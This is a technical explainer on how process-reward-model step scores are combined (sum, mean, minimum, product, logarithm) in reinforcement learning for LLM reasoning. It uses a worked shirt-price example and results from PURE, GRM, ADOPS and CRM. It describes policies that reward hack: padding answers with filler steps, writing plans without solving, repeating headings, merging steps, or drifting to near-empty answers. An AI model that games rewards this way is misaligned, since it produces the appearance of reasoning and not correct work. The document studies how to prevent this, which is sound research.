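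The reported gains were large for 2024, when PRMs trained on automatic labels typically improved reinforcement learning by 1 or 2%. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, each already fine-tuned on its own correct solutions. Progress rewards improved the smaller model's accuracy by 11% and the larger model's by 15%, over 7% more than training with an outcome reward model alone. Training with progress rewards also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

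### Paying now and subtracting later

A PRM provides rewards rather than the potentials that shaping needs. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert almost any bonus into shaping form. The method adds each bonus as usual, then subtracts them all at the end of the episode. The paper extends this to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which can also subtract each bonus sooner. GRM must subtract every bonus exactly once, in full, and never before the agent has received it.

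For the shirt answer, subtracting at the end gives rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and −2.1. The last step's own score of 0.9 cancels out because the method adds and subtracts it at the same step. The return from step 3 is 0.4 − 2.1 = −1.7, which is the negative of the first two rewards' sum. Padding or correcting the rest of the answer would leave this return at −1.7, so the guarantee holds from every step onwards.

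Discounting makes delayed subtraction a problem because a later deduction counts for less, so it has to be larger to cancel an earlier bonus. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 moves, a deduction on the last move has to be about 23,000 times the size of a first-move bonus to cancel it. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* when they tested Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without a bonus for exploring. When they subtracted the exploration bonus at the end, the agent never scored. Subtracting it one move later worked better, but significantly worse than leaving the bonus unmodified.

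Their alternative, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best. If an action is worse for the real task but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus. If the bonuses would make a good action look worse, ADOPS raises that action's bonus. A version that phased in these corrections during training beat the unmodified bonus ($p = 0.038$).

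The 2026 paper by Forbes and colleagues adapts both methods to PRMs. Its GRM rule assumes no discounting and subtracts the answer's own mean score $m$ from every step:

$$r'_k = r_k - m .$$

Subtracting the shirt answer's mean of 0.75 from its step scores gives rewards of 0.15, 0.05, −0.35 and 0.15, which total zero. The step rewards of any other answer also total zero, even if it is padded with extra steps, so only the outcome reward can make one answer's total higher than another's. The adapted ADOPS adjusts step rewards according to whether the finished answer is correct. In a wrong answer, it lowers a step's reward if the step scores would otherwise let the answer match or beat the best right one. In a right answer, it raises a step's reward if low step scores would otherwise leave the answer behind another right one.

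### The audit

Forbes and colleagues tested the rules on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 existing rollouts for 5,750 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Each reasoning step in a rollout has a label of +1 for good or −1 for bad. They added these labels to the outcome reward and checked which rollouts had the highest total for each prompt. They didn't train a model, so the results show which of these existing answers each rule would favour, not what a policy would learn to write.

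| Step reward | Right and ranked best | Right but not ranked best | Wrong but ranked best | Wrong and not ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% is less worrying than it looks, because with about 15 rollouts per prompt, most right answers are bound to miss first place unless they tie. Many may have ranked below a longer right answer, which still gives the model an incentive to write more steps, though not necessarily to get the answer wrong. The 3.2% is more worrying because it means about three in ten top-ranked rollouts were wrong.

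Delta's 13.5% is also less bad than it seems. Its step rewards add up to the first step's label, so if a right answer earns 1, a right answer with a good first step totals 2 and a wrong answer with a good first step totals 1. Leaving aside one-step answers, a wrong answer can't rank best if any right answer to the same prompt had a good first step. Since only 0.6% of rollouts were right but not ranked best, much of the 13.5% probably comes from prompts that no rollout got right. GRM gives every answer to such a prompt a total of zero, and the audit only treats a positive total as best, so none of those answers count.

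The zeros for GRM follow from its formula, which makes every answer's step rewards total zero. Ranking by total reward is then the same as ranking by outcome reward, whatever the labels are, so the audit confirms only that the arithmetic works.

### From whole answers to single steps

Under the mean-subtracting rule, the step rewards contribute this much to the return that PPO uses for step $t$:

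$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{n}(r_k - m) = (t-1)\,m - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} r_k .$$

When the policy chooses step $t$, the scores in the last sum are already fixed, but it can still increase the return by raising $m$, the mean score of the finished answer. The table compares this with the older method of subtracting everything at the end. The padded version inserts two filler steps, each scoring 0.95, just before the wrong subtraction that was at step 3.

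| Version of the shirt answer | Total of step rewards | Return from step 3, mean subtracted | Return from step 3, all subtracted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| Padding | 0 | −0.07 | −1.70 |
| Mistake corrected | 0 | 0.05 | −1.70 |

So a policy trained on returns gains 0.13 by writing filler at that point, although both answers have the same total and the same wrong result. Correcting the mistake gains more, but seven filler steps would gain slightly more than the correction, as they did under a plain mean. The incentive also grows with position. At step 21, anything that raises the final mean by 0.01 raises the return by 0.2.

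The guarantee for whole answers therefore doesn't cover these updates. The 2024 version of GRM subtracts a bonus only after the agent receives it, and the adapted version drops a condition of this kind. Subtracting the mean deducts part of the later steps' scores from step 1's reward. PPO ignores that earlier deduction when it updates the later steps, and the same mismatch lets filler gain under Delta. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the corresponding condition for the end-of-episode method, which is that a step's shaping reward must not depend on later actions.

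According to the 2024 paper by Forbes and colleagues, an earlier method for converting arbitrary rewards into shaping form turned out to preserve the best choice only for the first action of an episode, so later actions could still be wrong.

ADOPS is better justified in principle, because its rule compares returns at each step. But the rule requires the highest step-score total that a right answer could still reach from the same point. Sampled answers to one question usually diverge within a few words, so a trainer would rarely have another right answer that continues from that point and would have to estimate the total.

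If GRPO instead gives each answer a single total reward, the mean-subtracting rule keeps its guarantee, but the step scores then have no effect on training. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in whether the model can answer correctly before and after using a tool, and applies this reward to whole rollouts under GRPO. Its estimates are approximate and GRPO normalises the rewards, so *TACO* uses shaping theory to argue that the design is sound but does not claim that the best policy is sure to stay the same.

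## What changes when the worst step sets the reward?

Potential-based shaping protects the best answer by making the step scores cancel, which leaves them little lasting influence on what the policy writes. Cheng and colleagues wanted the scores to guide training, so they replaced the sum itself. Their method, PURE (from "process supervised reinforcement learning"), judges an answer by its worst step. They presented it in *Stop Summation* at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The policy maximises

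$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\right] .$$

Multiplying the step scores would also have matched how developers rank finished answers. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected this option in an earlier post about the method because a product can't handle negative step scores and shrinks towards zero in long answers.

When the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can never raise it. A filler step lowers the reward if it scores below the worst step and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Good steps also can't make up for a bad one, which Pan and colleagues note as a difference from summing the scores. In the shirt example, padding, splitting and merging all leave the minimum at 0.4. Correcting the subtraction raises it to 0.8, the score of step 2.

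### From one minimum to a return for each step

The minimum describes a whole answer, but the training algorithm needs a return for each step. If step $w$ is the worst one, PURE sets

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

For every step up to $w$, this is the worst step's score. Cheng and colleagues reason that the earlier steps led the policy to write the bad one, so they share its return, while the later steps did not affect the minimum.

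To get these returns without rewriting the training code, they transform the step scores and then let the algorithm add them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i .$$

The fraction is a softmax, a standard way of turning numbers into weights that add up to 1. The minus sign gives the largest weight to the lowest score. The temperature $T$ controls how concentrated the weights are. Compared with the worst step, step $i$ has a weight of

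$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_i - r_w}{T}\right),$$

which goes to zero as $T$ does, provided that $r_i$ is higher than $r_w$. In the limit the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets zero. Summing from any step up to $w$ then gives $r_w$, and summing from any later step gives zero, which is the rule above. (If two steps tie for worst, each gets half the weight, so the steps after the first of them have half the return.)

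Cheng and colleagues trained with $T = 0.1$. For the shirt answer, this comes close to the exact rule:

| Step of the shirt answer | Score | Return under a sum | Return under the exact minimum | Return at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of three shirts | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.414 |
| 2. Size of the discount | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.408 |
| 3. Wrong subtraction | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.394 |
| 4. Adding delivery | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.006 |

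### A small leak

At any temperature above zero the total is a weighted average, so good steps still dilute the bad one a little.

| Version of the shirt answer | Exact minimum | Total at $T = 0.1$ | Total at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.414 | 0.703 |
| Padding | 0.4 | 0.418 | 0.774 |
| Splitting | 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.738 |
| Merging | 0.4 | 0.407 | 0.674 |
| Mistake corrected | 0.8 | 0.852 | 0.873 |

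At $T = 1$, the totals are close to the plain mean, and the incentive to pad is nearly as strong as it is under the mean. At $T = 0.1$, two filler steps add only 0.004 to the total, about a hundredth of what correcting the mistake adds.

The leak is larger when the scores are close together. Suppose the worst step scores $d$ less than the other $k$ steps, which all have the same score. The total then exceeds the minimum by

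$$\frac{k\,d}{k + e^{d/T}} .$$

The term $e^{d/T}$ is the number of good steps it takes to halve the worst step's weight. With $T$ at 0.1, that number is about 148 for a gap of 0.5 but less than three for a gap of 0.1. So padding raises the reward more once the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes. The same two fillers add 0.017 to the corrected shirt answer, four times what they add to the wrong one. The gain from padding is limited, though, because a weighted average never exceeds the highest score.

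### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, one general and two specialised in mathematics. They used about 8,000 problems from the harder levels of MATH, sampling eight answers to each from the policy. Their PRM, trained on PRM800K, scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, above the previous best of 56.5.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice on the same PRM's scores, once summing them and once taking the minimum. The summed run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The run that took the minimum was still stable after 200 steps.

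The policy trained on summed step scores had learned to plan without solving the problem. Asked to add three trigonometric terms, one policy of this kind wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" but never calculated a value. *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training records, shows that by training step 300 in the summed run, the total of the step scores had risen but almost none of the answers were right.

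Here are the five-benchmark averages for all three models. The runs in the last column used no known answers at all.

| Base model | Untrained | Outcome reward alone | Minimum step score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

These figures support the claim that step scores combined this way can do about as well as checking the answers, but not that they do better. Two of the five benchmarks are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by two thirds of a point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the minimum did better on the three larger benchmarks, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, and solved two fewer AIME problems.

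The table also reports each run's best checkpoint. The team saved one every 50 steps, so there were up to ten to choose from for the two mathematics models. Choosing the best one inflates every trained model's score relative to the untrained model's, but it matters less when comparing two trained models with the same number of checkpoints. It couldn't have helped the summed run, which collapsed before the first checkpoint.

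The clearest advantage over the outcome reward was speed. Training with the PRM reached the outcome-only run's accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the steps, and the run that used only the PRM did so at half the learning rate. However, each step requires running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on every answer, so the saving in computing time must be smaller than the saving in steps.

In *Logs of PURE*, summing step scores did not always make training collapse. A summed run with known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems also collapsed, but one with answers for all 8,000 trained stably and reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum with the same answers. So in this setup, using the minimum made the difference between success and failure only when outcome rewards were scarce. Sums can still fail when answers are available, since Gao and colleagues' summed run collapsed despite an outcome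 reward on every question, though with a weaker PRM.

### One giant step

Replacing the sum with the minimum did not settle how to choose the baseline. Cheng and colleagues used a leave-one-out baseline, computed from the other answers to the same question. Their first version was the one that taught the policy to answer in a single step. It subtracted those answers' average reward per step, $b$, from every step's reward, so an answer with $n$ steps and a total of $R$ has an advantage, counted from its first step, of

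$$A_1 = R - n\,b .$$

When $b$ is positive, each extra step lowers an answer's total by $b$, and this penalty grows as the policy shifts to fewer steps. Suppose every answer has an $R$ of 0.4. In a group of four-step answers, $b$ is 0.1 and each answer's total is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. Once the rest of the group has switched to single steps, $b$ is 0.4 and a four-step answer's total is $0.4 - 1.6 = -1.2$.

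The PRM scored one step for every blank line, so the policy learned to avoid blank lines. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the policy had to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. In a single long step, it placed the corners at coordinates that don't fit those lengths and got the square root of 545 instead of the correct 30.

The version that worked subtracts a baseline from each token's return, not from each step's reward. With $K$ answers per question and a limit of $N$ tokens, the advantage at token $t$ of answer $i$ is

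$$A_{i,t} = G_{i,t} - \frac{1}{(K-1)\,N}\sum_{k \ne i}\sum_{l=1}^{N} G_{k,l} .$$

The formula subtracts the same amount once from every token in the answer, however many steps the answer contains, so a model can no longer avoid a subtraction by merging steps. Zhang and colleagues adopted the same formula for their reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome*.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that dividing by the token limit instead of the real length of the answers avoids biasing the policy towards shorter responses. It also makes the baseline very small. The limit was 8,192 tokens, so if the other answers have 800 tokens each, all with a return of 0.4, the baseline is 0.04. The shirt answer, with its minimum of 0.4, would then have an advantage of about +0.36 up to and including the wrong subtraction, and training would make that mistake more likely.

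This didn't seriously disrupt PURE's training because its PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. With the baseline so close to zero, the sign of the lowest score largely determines whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Anyone who applies the same formula to a PRM that scores between 0 and 1 would probably have to shift the scores first.

The minimum also seems to work with other ways of estimating advantages. Using step scores and outcome rewards together on Qwen2.5-7B, the team replaced the leave-one-out baseline in separate runs with GRPO, a learned value network, and REINFORCE++, a simpler algorithm. All the runs looked similar for the first 150 training steps. REINFORCE++ had a spike around step 220. The value network was slightly steadier towards the end, but it made the forward and backward passes take about 30% longer.

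### More steps, more chances of a low score

Even with a neutral baseline, a minimum favours short answers. PRM scores vary among perfectly good steps, and each further step is another chance to draw a low one. If $n$ scores fall evenly and independently between $a$ and $b$, their expected minimum is

$$a + \frac{b-a}{n+1} .$$

If good steps score between 0.8 and 1, the lowest score averages 0.84 with four steps and 0.81 with twenty. The shorter of two flawless solutions to the same problem therefore earns a higher reward on average.

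A difference of 0.03 is small compared with the 0.4 that the shirt answer gains from a correct subtraction. But it could matter late in training, when most answers to a question contain no mistakes. PURE's leave-one-out baseline keeps the difference at its original size, while GRPO's normalisation can magnify it, just as it can magnify small gains in the mean.

False alarms do more damage when the worst step sets the reward. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of correct steps. A correct four-step solution has a 92% chance of avoiding a false alarm, a twenty-step solution has a 67% chance, and a forty-step solution has less than a 50% chance. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and PRMs judge those solutions less well. PURE's PRM scored 69.0 on the ProcessBench questions from GSM8K, but only 45.9 on those from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

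The temperature reduces this bias because a weighted average depends less on the single lowest score. With $T = 0.1$ and the same spread of good scores, the expected total is about 0.88 for four steps and 0.87 for twenty. However, this setting still rewards a little padding. Lowering $T$ removes that reward but brings back the bias against long solutions.

Cheng and colleagues tested three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best average, 45.6%, compared with 42.8% for both 0.01 and 1. This result may be unreliable. They describe these runs as combining step scores with outcome rewards, but the five benchmark scores for 0.1 exactly match those of their run without outcome rewards, so one of the two runs may be mislabeled.

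At the extreme, a model can avoid low scores by writing almost nothing. In PURE's runs without outcome rewards, the models eventually drifted to near-empty answers.

### Where the credit goes

A PRM scores every step, but the exact minimum uses only one of those scores per answer. The steps before the worst one all get the same return, and the steps after it get zero. If the worst step is equally likely to be anywhere, nearly half of a long answer comes after it on average.

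*Stop Summation* illustrates its rule with the nine-step rollout that came up in connection with Delta, three steps of planning followed by six of solution. At $T = 1$, the setting used for the illustration, the returns look sensible. They are all negative, and the lowest, −0.32, belongs to the first wrong step, which is step 5. At the 0.1 used in training, the same scores give quite different returns:

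| Steps of the rollout | PRM scores | Return at $T = 1$ | Return at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.75 to 0.99 | −0.14 to −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5, the first wrong step | −0.53 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7, the worst step | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8–9 | −0.22 and −0.32 | −0.08 and −0.05 | about −0.01 |

Step 4 of the solution scored 0.90 but now gets the same penalty as the mistake right after it. The last two steps get almost no penalty, even though their scores are also negative.

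This is less wasteful than it sounds, because training averages over many answers. If another answer opens the same way and then avoids the mistake, the opening gets a positive return there. Over enough answers, the good opening gets a higher average return than the mistake. But the policy has to learn this by comparing answers, much as it would with an outcome reward, even though the PRM had already scored each step separately.

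When scores are positive, the return rule can make training favour a worse step over a better one. Suppose the policy has written the first three steps of the shirt answer and is choosing the fourth. A correct delivery step scoring 0.9 has a return of 0, because the worst step, which scored 0.4, came earlier. A muddled line scoring 0.3 would become the new worst step, so its return is 0.3. Choosing it lowers the answer's minimum from 0.4 to 0.3, but that reduces the returns of steps 1 to 3, which the policy has already written.

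Delta has the same mismatch. Negative scores remove most of the problem here, because a muddled line scoring −0.3 has a return of −0.3, which is lower than the correct step's 0. PURE's PRM therefore avoids the worst case. Among steps with positive scores, however, the rule still gives a step that is slightly worse than everything before it a higher return than a better step. This follows from the formula, but the reported runs don't isolate how much it matters in practice.

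A simpler use of the minimum avoids this problem. The trainer can give the whole answer one reward equal to its lowest score and apply the resulting advantage to every token. The muddled line then lowers the reward of every step, including its own. The drawback is that every step in an answer gets the same credit. Fan and colleagues used this method in PROSE, where the minimum improved accuracy on medical questions and the mean did not.

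### Later comparisons

Zhang and colleagues included PURE in their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the five benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, Zhang and colleagues' results for PURE without outcome rewards average 48.0%, close to the 49.3% in *Stop Summation*. Their outcome-only run averages 49.1%, so the two methods are again roughly level, though PURE is now slightly behind rather than slightly ahead. The two papers differ more on individual benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' score for PURE is 5.8 points lower than the one in *Stop Summation* on MATH500 and 10 points higher on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems.

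In the same comparison, training on an ordinary PRM with summed rewards gave an average of 41.6%. PURE's lead of more than 6 points can't all be credited to the minimum, because the ordinary PRM was trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels and PURE's was trained on human ones. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues propose also sums its step rewards, and it beat both at 53.6%. Each of its step rewards is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. This suggests that a sum can work well when the step scores are designed to be added.

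A study of software testing compares aggregation rules more cleanly. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write tests for faulty programs. A test succeeds if its input makes the program go wrong and the model predicts the correct output. The model reasons in set stages, mainly analysing the bug, designing the test and predicting the output. The researchers combined the same PRM's scores in four ways, added the result to the outcome reward and gave each answer a single advantage. A fifth version kept a separate advantage for each step.

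| Use of the step scores | Tests that succeed |
|---|---|
| None, outcome reward alone | 25.17% |
| Last score | 23.80% |
| Mean | 24.71% |
| Product | 25.86% |
| Minimum | 26.77% |
| Separate advantage for each step | 27.69% |

Taking the minimum was the best way to reduce the step scores to one number, while taking the mean did slightly worse than using no step scores. But out of 437 evaluation tasks, the minimum led the outcome reward by only seven and trailed the separate advantages by four. Fan and colleagues found the same order for the minimum and the mean. The test provides little evidence about padding because its format gives the model less freedom to choose how many steps to write.

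The last row fits the objection that a minimum throws away information. For that row, Gan and colleagues compare each step's reward with the rewards at the same stage of the other answers, so a good analysis can gain even if the output prediction is weak. They also add the step scores only when the whole test succeeds. They describe no such condition for the four combined rewards, so some of the improvement may come from ignoring the PRM on failed answers.

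*VeriGate* argues that the minimum and the product are both brittle because one biased step score can distort the reward for an entire answer. It also reports that training directly on a single combined PRM score raised that score but left the share of correct answers flat. *VeriGate* therefore uses only the outcome reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. On MATH, every answer was wrong for 46% of the questions with an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 42% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

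In those all-wrong groups, *VeriGate* goes back to summing the scores from each step onwards, then subtracts the group's average return and divides by the standard deviation. It proves that the advantages stay the same if all the returns for a question are shifted or rescaled equally, but padding one answer doesn't change them all equally. In a group made up of the original and the padded shirt answers, the average return is about 2.4. The opening step's return is 0.6 above that average in the original answer and 2.5 above it in the padded one, so training favours the opening more strongly when filler follows. The gate limits how often this can happen, because *VeriGate* uses the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong.

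## What does multiplying step scores reward?

The minimum uses only the worst step's score. Multiplying the scores uses all of them, and good steps still can't make up for a bad one. Developers often rank finished answers by their product, which suits reasoning where one error spoils the whole. If $p_k$ is the chance that step $k$ is right given that all the earlier steps are right, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ steps are right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n .$$

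Read this way, the shirt answer's scores mean that the whole calculation has a 26% chance of being valid.

### When splitting changes nothing

Scores with this meaning have the same product however the policy divides its work into steps. Suppose step 1 has a 0.9 chance of being right, and the policy splits it into "One shirt costs 20 euros" and "So three shirts cost 60 euros". The first piece copies the question and is certain to be right, so it scores 1. The second piece scores 0.9, so the product is still 0.9. Merging steps 2 and 3 creates a step that is right only if both parts are, so it scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A filler step that is certain to be true scores 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

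The example's PRM scores don't follow this rule. Each filler scores 0.95, each half of step 1 scores 0.9, and the merged step scores 0.4 instead of 0.32.

| Version of the shirt answer | Product | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | −1.35 |
| Padding | 0.23 | −1.45 |
| Splitting | 0.23 | −1.46 |
| Merging | 0.32 | −1.13 |
| Mistake corrected | 0.58 | −0.54 |

Correcting the mistake gives by far the highest reward, and padding lowers the reward. But merging steps raises the product by a quarter without improving the mathematics, so the policy is rewarded for writing fewer, larger steps. The penalty for extra steps compounds with length. If every good step scores 0.95, a flawless 21-step solution has a product of 0.34, the same as a four-step solution with three good steps and one that scores 0.4.

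Multiplying step scores requires each score to be the chance that a step is valid given that all previous steps are right. Most PRMs come close to this definition but don't meet it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the score as the predicted chance that a step is valid given the prompt and all previous steps, which may contain mistakes. A PRM trained to mark everything after the first mistake as wrong would also give step 4 of the shirt answer a low score, so the product would count the same mistake twice. Scores that estimate eventual success cause a different problem. If the policy has an 80% chance of success and writes three filler steps, each one scores 0.8. Together they cut the product almost in half, although the chance of success hasn't changed.

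Larger steps may also benefit from their length. *CoLD* (2025) argues that PRMs score longer steps higher regardless of reasoning quality, although the PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested barely reacted to wordier steps. Multiplying ordinary PRM scores could therefore lead to the same one-step answers as the badly chosen baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried. Like the mean, the product also favours a single safe sentence over an attempt at the problem.

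### Turning the product into a sum

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\ln(r_1 \times \dots \times r_n) = \ln r_1 + \dots + \ln r_n .$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore add up $\ln r_k$ in the usual way. As with capped scores, no extra step can raise the total, because scores never exceed 1 and every term is therefore zero or negative. For scores near 1, $\ln r$ is almost the same as $r - 1$, so good steps get about the same reward as if the trainer subtracted 1 from every score. Low scores get much larger penalties, such as −0.92 for a score of 0.4 and −3.0 for 0.05.

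These large penalties are risky when the PRM is wrong. If it gives a correct step 0.05, that lowers the answer's score about as much as 58 ordinary steps at 0.95 would. This is an example of the brittleness that *VeriGate* criticizes.

Taking the logarithm also changes which policy scores higher on average. Suppose half of a policy's answers have a 90% chance of being valid and the other half have a 1% chance. On average, 45.5% of its answers are valid, more than for a policy whose answers all have a 30% chance. But the average logarithm of its chances is lower, at −2.36 compared with −1.20 for the steadier policy. Training on the logarithm therefore favours avoiding answers that are very unlikely to be valid, even if that means giving up some very good ones.

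### A signal that fades with length

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) compares maximising the number of correct steps with maximising the chance that every step is correct, in multi-stage processes ranging from chip manufacturing to language-model reasoning. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A policy rewarded for the number of correct steps would average 99% of the maximum reward while nearly two thirds of its chains were invalid.

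Maximising the product directly has a cost early in training. With $H$ steps of accuracy $p$, the expected sum is $Hp$ and the chance of a valid chain is $p^H$. A small improvement in $p$ raises the sum at a rate of $H$ and the product at a rate of

$$H\,p^{H-1} .$$

The learning signal from the product is therefore only $p^{H-1}$ times as large. At 95% accuracy over 100 steps, this factor is $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.006. If each step scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, about one chain in 170 has a product of 1. A GRPO group of eight answers has about a 5% chance of containing such a chain. The policy learns nothing from the other groups because every answer in them gets the same reward.

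Emadi proposes starting with the sum and moving to the product as the policy improves, by maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{sum}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{product}}$$

and raising $\lambda$ from near 0 towards 1. The paper proves that the mixture keeps at least a fraction $c$ of the sum's learning signal as long as $\lambda$ is at most $1-c$ and the two objectives don't pull in opposite directions. With independent steps, the limit loosens as accuracy rises. To keep half of the signal over 100 steps, a trainer could give the product a weight of about 0.50 at 95% accuracy, 0.79 at 99%, and 1 from about 99.3%.

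Emadi derives this schedule but doesn't train a policy with it. The derivation also assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance. A language model can vary how many steps it writes, and the schedule starts with the sum, which causes step inflation. The policy might therefore learn to pad before the product has enough weight to discourage it.

In the paper's small experiment on this point, Emadi scored 50 chains of reasoning on GSM8K problems with an automatic check of their intermediate arithmetic. Eight chains had at least 80% of their steps rated correct but gave a wrong final answer. In six of those eight, the check rated every step correct, so a product of the ratings would also have been perfect. The check missed errors in setting up the problem or extracting the answer, and no way of combining its ratings could have revealed them.

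Taking the logarithm of the product avoids the fading signal without a schedule. If a PRM gives each of $H$ steps a score of $p$, the logarithm is $H \ln p$. It rises with $p$ at a rate of $H/p$, slightly faster than the sum. This only works with graded scores, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

### Training scores that multiply

The conditional reward model (CRM) from *Linking Process to Outcome* learns scores meant to obey the rule of probability. Zhang and colleagues train it to predict $h_k$, the chance that the reasoning enters a wrong state at step $k$, given that it hasn't done so earlier. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The chance that an $n$-step solution never enters one is

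$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n) .$$

This definition matters when the policy makes a mistake and then fixes it. The mistake permanently lowers a product of plain correctness scores, but under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a mistake that the policy can still fix needn't lower the product. Their training data came from *Math-Shepherd*, whose hard labels roughly match the definition because they mark a step as bad when none of eight continuations reaches the correct answer.

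For a solution with the right answer, the training loss is $-\ln S_n$. For a wrong one whose first bad step is $z$, it is

$$-\ln(1-S_n) \;-\; \ln\left[h_z\,(1-h_1)\cdots(1-h_{z-1})\right] .$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that the first bad step is $z$. This term's loss alone is the ordinary cross-entropy with everything after the first mistake left out. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to train its supervised PRM. Zhang and colleagues add $-\ln(1-S_n)$, which ties the product of all the scores to the final outcome.

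Training on outcomes alone doesn't teach the model which step went wrong, because many different sets of step scores have the same product. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the labels for the first bad step and using the CRM to pick the best of 128 answers on MATH500. Accuracy was 38.2% without those labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 56.6% with all of them, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a CRM as a baseline on a mixture that includes solutions with no step labels. For those solutions, only the product and the final outcome enter the loss.

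### Reinforcement learning with a CRM

In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is $\ln(1-h_k)$. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 math problems. They sampled four answers to each problem and used blank lines to separate steps. The last column of the table gives the average over their six benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average of six |
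|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM scores | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Logarithm of ordinary PRM scores | 71.4% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 35.3% |
| CRM without the logarithm, $1-h_k$ | 71.4% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 48.5% |
| Outcome reward alone | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| CRM and outcome reward | 80.4% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 49.7% |

The CRM does beat the outcome reward, but by less than the averages suggest. Its lead is 1.3 to 1.6 points on the three benchmarks shown. Much of the rest of its average lead comes from AIME 2024, where the CRM policy solved 13 of the 30 problems and the outcome-only policy solved nine. Adding the outcome reward to the CRM reduced the number solved from 13 to ten, which gives some idea of how noisy these counts are.

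Zhang and colleagues tracked reward hacking by measuring repetition in each answer. They calculated the proportion of two-word sequences that duplicated others, did the same for three-word sequences, and used the higher figure. With ordinary PRM scores, it came close to its maximum of 1. One policy, asked for the sum of nine terms of a sequence, got the calculation wrong and then wrote the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms:" repeatedly in a numbered list. Each repeated line was a new step, so this is the kind of step inflation Gao and colleagues had found, and it didn't develop in the CRM run.

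Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores caused the opposite failure: answers became drastically shorter. This is the most direct evidence of what happens when a trainer multiplies scores that weren't designed for it, and it agrees with the arithmetic, since every extra step lowers the product. The CRM used the same logarithm and stayed stable, so its success must depend on its scores as well as the formula.

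The run that used $1-h_k$ is harder to interpret. These rewards are positive, so adding them up should encourage padding, yet Zhang and colleagues report that answers became shorter in this run too. Its results are also identical to those of the run that used the logarithm of ordinary PRM scores on four of the six benchmarks. Both policies may have collapsed so early that they had barely changed, or someone may have copied figures into the wrong row. Either way, this run is weak evidence that the logarithm is necessary.

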